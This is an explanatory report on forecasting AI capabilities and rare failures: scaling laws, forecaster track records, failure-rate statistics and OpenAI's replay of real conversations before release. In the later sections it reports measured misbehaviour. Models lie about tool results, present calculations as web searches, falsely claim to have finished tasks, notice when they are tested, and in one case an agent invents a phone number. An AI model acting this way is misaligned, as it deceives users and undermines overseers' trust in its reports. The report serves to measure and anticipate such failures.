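Developers have had some success forecasting scores on tasks they already test. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of how often it would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. OpenAI based the forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

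The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because scores of zero give no trend to extrapolate. One remedy is to give them more attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a scaling law to the rate of success within k attempts and finds that the choice of k affects how predictable the score is.

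Other tasks have gone against the trend. Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the decline, and OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained on different data with the same amount of computation can also differ in what they do well.

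A better predictor may still work when a simple formula fails. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of fitting a formula, to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

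A forecast with an average error of two percentage points is accurate enough for a retailer to choose between a model that handles 60% of orders and one that handles 75%. It is much less useful near the top of the scale. If the forecast is 97% and the true figure is 99%, the retailer will expect three times as many failures as it gets. The method also needs scores from earlier in training, so it can't help someone planning before the run starts.

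### Success on a single task

Even a perfect forecast of a model's average performance would not show which tasks it will fail. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* on tests of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, using questions that included sums, anagrams and geography. The models failed more often on questions that people find difficult, but there was no level of difficulty below which they stopped making mistakes, so people could not safely rely on them even for easy work. Larger models with more post-training also declined fewer questions, and often gave a wrong answer where an earlier model had avoided answering.

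Those models are old, and current ones would get nearly all such sums right. But forecasters still face a more general problem, because a single scale of human difficulty leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. A 2025 follow-up study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used 18 scales instead, covering things like how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question requires. The researchers had a language model rate about 16,000 questions on every scale, then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a particular model would succeed. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 88% of the predictions were right.

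That figure should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting success, which is 80% if the model answers 80% of questions correctly. The forecasts were also weaker for kinds of task missing from the program's training data. Still, unlike an average, the approach could give the retailer a forecast for a new type of order before anyone has run the assistant on it.

All of these methods predict test results, which can differ from what a system can do in practice. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate a system's abilities. Developers can train for the kinds of task in a benchmark, which inflates the score, while an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a web page that asks it to prove it is human. When they gave an agent the whole job of publishing a simple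 iPhone app, it succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a person. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a test of its coding would not have revealed.

### The record of human forecasters

When nobody has a formula, people forecast by judgement. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for predictions, including experts and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four questions were about how well AI would perform on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

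Across all the tournament's resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

A later survey went better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results for 2025 with the predictions of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work and expecting rapid progress:

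| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Timing contributed a lot to the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of the following year. Those who answered after the announcement could take the score into account, and they gave higher forecasts.

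In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 he had joined the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

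Forecasts about mathematical research were further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

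Todd attributes the errors in his early forecasts to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark could represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This resembles the addition example, where low scores made improvement hard to see. Scaling laws didn't prevent these errors, in part because a forecast of pre-training loss covers only one of the four sources of progress Todd lists. The other three are reinforcement learning (training by reward), extra computing when the model answers, and better software around the model.

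Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

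Past forecasts also provide less evidence of forecasters' accuracy than their number suggests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that too few predictions have come due to judge how well calibrated forecasters are. Many of the outcomes in those that have come due also share a cause. If one improvement in training raises scores on every benchmark at once, a forecaster who missed it will be wrong about all of them, so ten wrong forecasts may reflect little more than one mistake.

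### Which capability claims are known

The pre-training loss of a developer's next model counts as "known" if the developer has already fitted a scaling law to smaller models built in the same way and isn't extrapolating much further than it has before. It seems reasonable to claim an accuracy of about 0.05, since the refitted constant E alone has a standard error of 0.03. Outsiders usually lack the data to make the same forecast.

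A developer can normally find out a model's average score on an existing benchmark with some effort. Before training, this requires building and testing smaller models, and the forecast may be off by several points, or fail altogether if performance on the task doesn't follow the usual pattern. After training, the developer just has to run the benchmark. With some effort, a developer can also estimate the probability that a model will succeed at a particular new task, if the task resembles others that somebody has rated and tested.

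Testers can show that a model is able to do something by watching it do so, although they need repeated trials to learn how reliably it does it. Showing that a model *can't* do something is harder, because a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one and some abilities are discovered only after the public starts using the model. Predictions about models that don't exist yet have been even less reliable. Most forecasters, for example, wrongly expected the FrontierMath benchmark to remain difficult for years. A retailer should therefore be cautious if a developer promises that next year's models won't be able to forge a convincing receipt.

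## How much a given number of tests can show about rare failures

Tests that find no failures give some evidence that an AI system is reliable, but they don't rule out rare failures. Suppose a retailer worries that its assistant will give one customer another customer's home address. If its testers run 10,000 simulated conversations and find no leaks, the assistant could still leak thousands of addresses in its first month, because it may have far more conversations with customers than the testers ran.

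### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a leak in one conversation. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes, so the testers can rule out any p that would give it a chance below 5%. The borderline value is found as follows:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n tests with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such sets of n tests would include a failure.

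| Clean tests | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks that this allows in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To lower the limit to one expected leak a month, the retailer needs 30 million tests without a leak, which equals three months of its real traffic. Even then, a leak rate at that limit would mean a 63% chance of at least one leak in any month. A single leak during testing would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

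Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. For a standard error of 10% of the rate, testers need to see about 100 failures. If the assistant grants forbidden refunds in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, seeing that many takes about a million tests. For a one-in-a-billion event, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that it takes about 100 billion.

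Tail risk is the risk from behaviour too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. It grows with the number of users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message happens about 2,500 times a day.

### What the rule takes for granted

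The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers write 100 scripts and run each 100 times, they have 10,000 conversations but perhaps only 100 independent tests. In the worst case, where each script either always causes a leak or never does, the limit is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

It also assumes that the tests contain the same mix of requests and situations as real use. Even small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one request, they estimated the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at about 1 in 7 million, but at about 1 in 700 for the worst of its rewordings. Replaying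 real conversations, as OpenAI has done, brings the test requests closer to what customers send, though future customers may still ask for different things.

Finally, the limit of 3/n assumes that the program checking the transcripts catches every failure. If it spots only half of the leaks, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it also raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 clean conversations, staff will have to read about 30,000 transcripts from 30 million tests. A result of no failures applies only to the kinds of failure the program looks for.

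### Aircraft and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) described the same limit for software of the kind that flies aircraft. They pointed out that showing a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per hour takes more than 100 million hours of testing, or over 11,000 years on one machine. By the rule of three, 1,000 copies of a system would have to run for 34 years without a failure. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical systems today require a failure rate of this order, which AI components alone can't currently guarantee.

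Adding a second safeguard can make failures much rarer if it fails independently of the first. If the assistant tries to leak an address in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and a filter independently misses 1 leak in 10,000, then only 1 conversation in 100 million should end in a leak. But a filter built on the same language model as the assistant could easily miss the same things. Butler and Finelli objected to assuming independence in safety systems that combine several separately written programs. Nobody can confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates without doing the testing that combining them was meant to avoid.

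Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through probabilities of future success. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every rate as equally plausible, and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then:

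t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a system that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. After 10,000 clean tests, the retailer's chance of a month with no leaks would be 10,000 in 10,010,000, or about 0.1%. After 30 million clean tests, it would be 75%. Anyone more confident than this must have some other reason, such as knowing how the system works.

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety*, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Any major change to the software would weaken the evidence, because the old version would have driven the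 earlier miles.

Chatbots are much easier to test than cars, because a company can run thousands of simulated conversations at once and nobody gets hurt. If each conversation cost a cent, 30 million would cost $300,000. A large retailer might pay that to check that serious leaks happen in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations. At the same price, measuring a one-in-a-billion event would take 100 billion conversations and cost $1 billion.

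### The probability behind a refusal

Counting failures discards information, since a reply that was almost certain to be safe counts the same as one that was safe by luck. Angell and colleagues showed how much luck can matter by sending 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

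Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They define the *elicitation probability* of a request as the probability that one random reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse requests than any in the test. The method estimates how much worse:

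1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the test set.
2. Turn each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never give a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest scores. For each, note S, the share of test requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
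5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

In a deployment of N requests, the highest score should be roughly the one that only 1 request in N reaches. Setting S = 1/N gives:

−ln N = aψ + b

ψ = −(ln N + b)/a

The forecast probability is then p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The paper prints the second formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it and appears to be a slip.)

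Here is an invented example. Among 100 test requests, the one most likely to cause a leak has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Among 1,000, the highest chance is 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52, and every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by two-thirds:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Its chance of causing a leak |
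|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Testers who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no leaks. But the forecast is that someone among the first 100,000 customers will send a message with a 1.7% chance of causing a leak. With the sign as printed, the formula would give over 99% instead of 1.7%.

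Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and the line is straight if they follow the one called the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with scaling laws, which makes it reasonable to try but doesn't prove that it holds.

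### How well the extrapolation worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, using requests that another model wrote to draw out dangerous technical information. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

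The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the bell curve. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. A developer can't tell from a single forecast whether it is one of these.

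Larger test sets reduced the average error. For deployments of 10,000 requests, it fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test requests to 1.29 with 1,000.

The team also forecast the total risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk over many requests can be high even if no single request is very dangerous, because small chances add up. With 1,000 test requests, the average error in estimating total risk was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

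In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling many replies and checking each for harmful content. In a smaller experiment that did sample replies, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

The method forecasts the effect of more requests of the same kind as those in the test set. If the test set contains only ordinary customers, its ten worst requests may be little help in predicting how the system will respond to a fraudster who has worked out how to get other people's addresses. The longest forecasts also covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test set, whereas going from 1,000 test conversations to the retailer's 10 million would mean forecasting for 10,000 times as many.

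Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen requests too, but under easy conditions. They split 7,725 rewordings at random into a test set and a "deployment" set, so most of the unseen requests were rewordings of requests in the test set.

### Making rare replies common

The forecasts depend on knowing each request's elicitation probability, and ordinary sampling is an expensive way to find it. A technique called importance sampling can do it with fewer replies. Testers draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves much more often, then correct for the alteration. If the real model gives a reply x with probability P(x), and the copy gives it with probability Q(x), then:

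chance of failure = average over the copy's replies of [P(x)/Q(x) if x is a failure, 0 if it isn't]

For instance, suppose the copy leaks an address in 1 reply out of 10, and each leaking reply is 100,000 times more probable from the copy than from the real model. A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy will contain about 100 leaks, each with a weight of 1/100,000. Adding up these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million, which is the real model's leak rate. Sampling directly from the real model would take about a million replies to produce one leak.

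With this technique, Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events, down to one in a billion, by training the altered copy specifically for each event. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even with the training included. On the older model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. By contrast, the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores rare replies by making small changes to earlier ones, found no examples in their tests once the probability fell below about 1 in 100,000.

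Yang and colleagues mostly studied simple events, such as whether a particular word appears in a reply, so that they could check their estimates against correct answers. A privacy leak can happen in many ways, and the altered copy may learn only some of them. The estimate will then usually be too low. Because the sample contains no leaks of the kinds the copy didn't learn, the usual warning sign, a few replies with very large weights, may not appear.

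Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of an altered copy. Their method starts many replies and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies unfinished replies that look unusual or seem likely to end in failure, drops some of the ordinary ones, and adjusts how much each reply counts so that the final estimate is right on average. In one test, the true probability of failure was about 1 in 80,000 and each run used 14,336 replies. Plain sampling would have found no failures in more than 80% of runs, while the best version of the new method found none in only 3%. But its estimates still varied a lot between runs, and it was only about twice as efficient overall.

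Its main advantage is that the same replies can be reused when the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition after a run, the better versions had errors of around 2% or less. Methods that rely on altered sampling gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on the original kind of failure.

All three methods need access to the model's internals, which a developer has and a retailer renting the model usually doesn't. With effort, the developer may therefore be able to estimate a leak rate of one in a million that the retailer can't. The published tests used small models and single replies. A customer-service conversation has many turns, so testers would also need to simulate the customer realistically.

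### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling works only if the testers can produce some failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Testers could not find an input that produces a particular code, but they could still estimate its probability by treating the codes as random.

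"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests ways to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token a language model's top choice, for tokens where this probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The correct answers came from running the model on over 4 billion inputs, but each method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

One method records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token and splits each state into two parts. It combines every first part with every second part, as though the parts were independent, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. The models tested were tiny, with at most four layers, and the behaviour was a single token, whereas a leak depends on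 a whole reply.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often produced no examples of the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high. They developed a third method with less bias, but the recombination method still scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A retailer worried about leaks might reasonably prefer the recombination method, since an estimate that is too high leads to some extra precautions, while an estimate of zero could lead to a bad release.

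*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates, layer by layer, how a network's weights transform a mathematical description of its inputs, without running any inputs. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error under 30%, whereas plain sampling with the same amount of computing would do worse than guessing zero.

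So far this works only for simple, untrained networks with random weights, and for inputs that follow a known formula. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation doesn't account for, which the researchers describe as a key open problem. The retailer's assistant has been trained, and its customers' messages follow no known formula, so nobody can yet calculate its leak rate this way.

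## Predicting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer that already runs a popular service can make its tests more like real use by replaying real conversations and having the new model answer messages that people wrote to the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared failure rates measured this way at OpenAI with the rates after release. It is the most direct test so far of whether a developer can forecast a model's misbehaviour.

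### The five steps

The researchers call the method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
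4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer told the retailer's old assistant that a parcel was late, got an apology, and then demanded a refund. In the replay, the new assistant answers the demand. If it grants forbidden refunds in 12 of 100,000 replays, the retailer should expect about 12 per 100,000 conversations after launch.

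The simulation stops after one reply, so the customer never reacts to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The method forecasts how much misbehaviour the graders will report, rather than how much will occur. A grader that misses half of all forbidden refunds will miss them both before and after release, so the forecast can still look perfectly accurate.

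### How OpenAI tested it

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so conversations with an assistant like the retailer's would have been excluded.

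They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing a tool's results, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and saying in the model's private reasoning that it was being tested.

The simulation was compared with two other prediction methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other method assumed that each rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model.

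For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which are a fair test of the method, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

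### Which way the rates moved

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three launches, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts got it right in 7 (54%), which is close to chance.

Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts showed no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the prompts 7 times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

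The simulation therefore has a clear advantage for large changes, but the evidence comes from just 13 cases, and only four of them concern GPT-5.4. With the misalignment categories included, the simulation predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

### The guess that nothing will change

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, because some are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the guess that nothing would change. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

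These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

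The method was most accurate at predicting how often a model would lie about tools. That rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation's estimate was within 5% of the new rate. But for made-up facts and harassment, OpenAI would have made more accurate predictions by assuming that the rates would stay the same.

To compare the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues scored each one by how surprising it made the actual count:

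loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked after release, and K is the number in which the behaviour occurred. A lower loss is better. The loss gives more weight to common behaviours. Underestimating the rate of made-up facts by a factor of 2.5 raised the simulation's loss more than underestimating the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, because made-up facts were about nine times as common.

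The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The table gives one-sided p-values. Each is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the method it is compared with, so a small value is evidence that the simulation is better.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
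|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, with errors in the rival forecasts corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that OpenAI registered before release did not significantly beat either rival. The April forecasts did beat the challenging prompts. The team then found mistakes in its figures for both rivals, and each correction made the simulation look worse. Because the team made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation.

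The no-change guess did well partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation was closer than the no-change guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for risk assessment. That seems right, but nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer has to rely on the simulation in all 20.

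### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model presents a calculation as a web search, is the strongest evidence that the method can find new behaviours. It is also the behaviour that the method predicted least accurately.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit detected the behaviour, so a simulation before release would have revealed it. This result is encouraging because nobody had written a test for the behaviour and the old conversations contained no examples of it, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

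The audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The team calculated that the audit should have caught any that occurred in at least 2.86 of every 100,000 replies. A behaviour this frequent would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and almost always at least 10 times. The calculation assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears 10 times, which is a strong assumption for an automated search for something nobody has described.

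The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was for a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. Chance in sampling can't explain the error. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast implies about three.

### Where the errors came from

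A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start sending different requests. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice, once on conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2, and once on conversations they had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The second run has the right requests, so any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the simulation (or from chance). The two errors multiply:

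actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate with new requests) × (rate with new requests / rate with old requests)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of the unfaithful simulation, and the second measures the effect of the change in requests. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation's flaws multiplied the error for calculator hacking by at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model on different software from what ChatGPT uses, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should have far fewer extreme errors.

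The small effect of changed requests is encouraging for the method, but these models came out only months apart and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, and for the median category they varied more during that time than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during these periods. The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period and now think it would have been better to use only the most recent ones.

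### Whether the model notices the test

Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label complete transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam. The real conversations it mislabelled were often from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

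The model's private reasoning showed a similar pattern. In 0.12% of real conversations, and in 62 to 76% of transcripts from its alignment evaluations, the reasoning included thoughts about how the model's work was being overseen or graded. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

Later work at OpenAI suggests that ordinary tests can mislead even when a model isn't behaving unusually well because it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, so a developer who used those scores to forecast behaviour would have been too pessimistic.

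### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay because its actions change things outside the conversation. If the retailer gave an unreleased assistant access to its payment system and replayed an old refund request, the assistant might send real money. But without access to any of the retailer's systems, the assistant can't look up the order, and the retailer will learn little from its behaviour.

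Williams and colleagues got round this by having a second language model invent the results of the agent's tool calls. They tried it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the invented results realistic, they gave the second model:

- the original record, so that it could return the same result when the new agent made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time;
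- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated endings of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own work this way, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

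They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when OpenAI's staff used it for coding. The paper doesn't compare this forecast with what happened, so the evidence for agents is weaker than for chat. That evidence shows that the simulation can reproduce the behaviour of an agent already in use, which is easier than predicting the behaviour of a new one.

### Public conversations as a substitute

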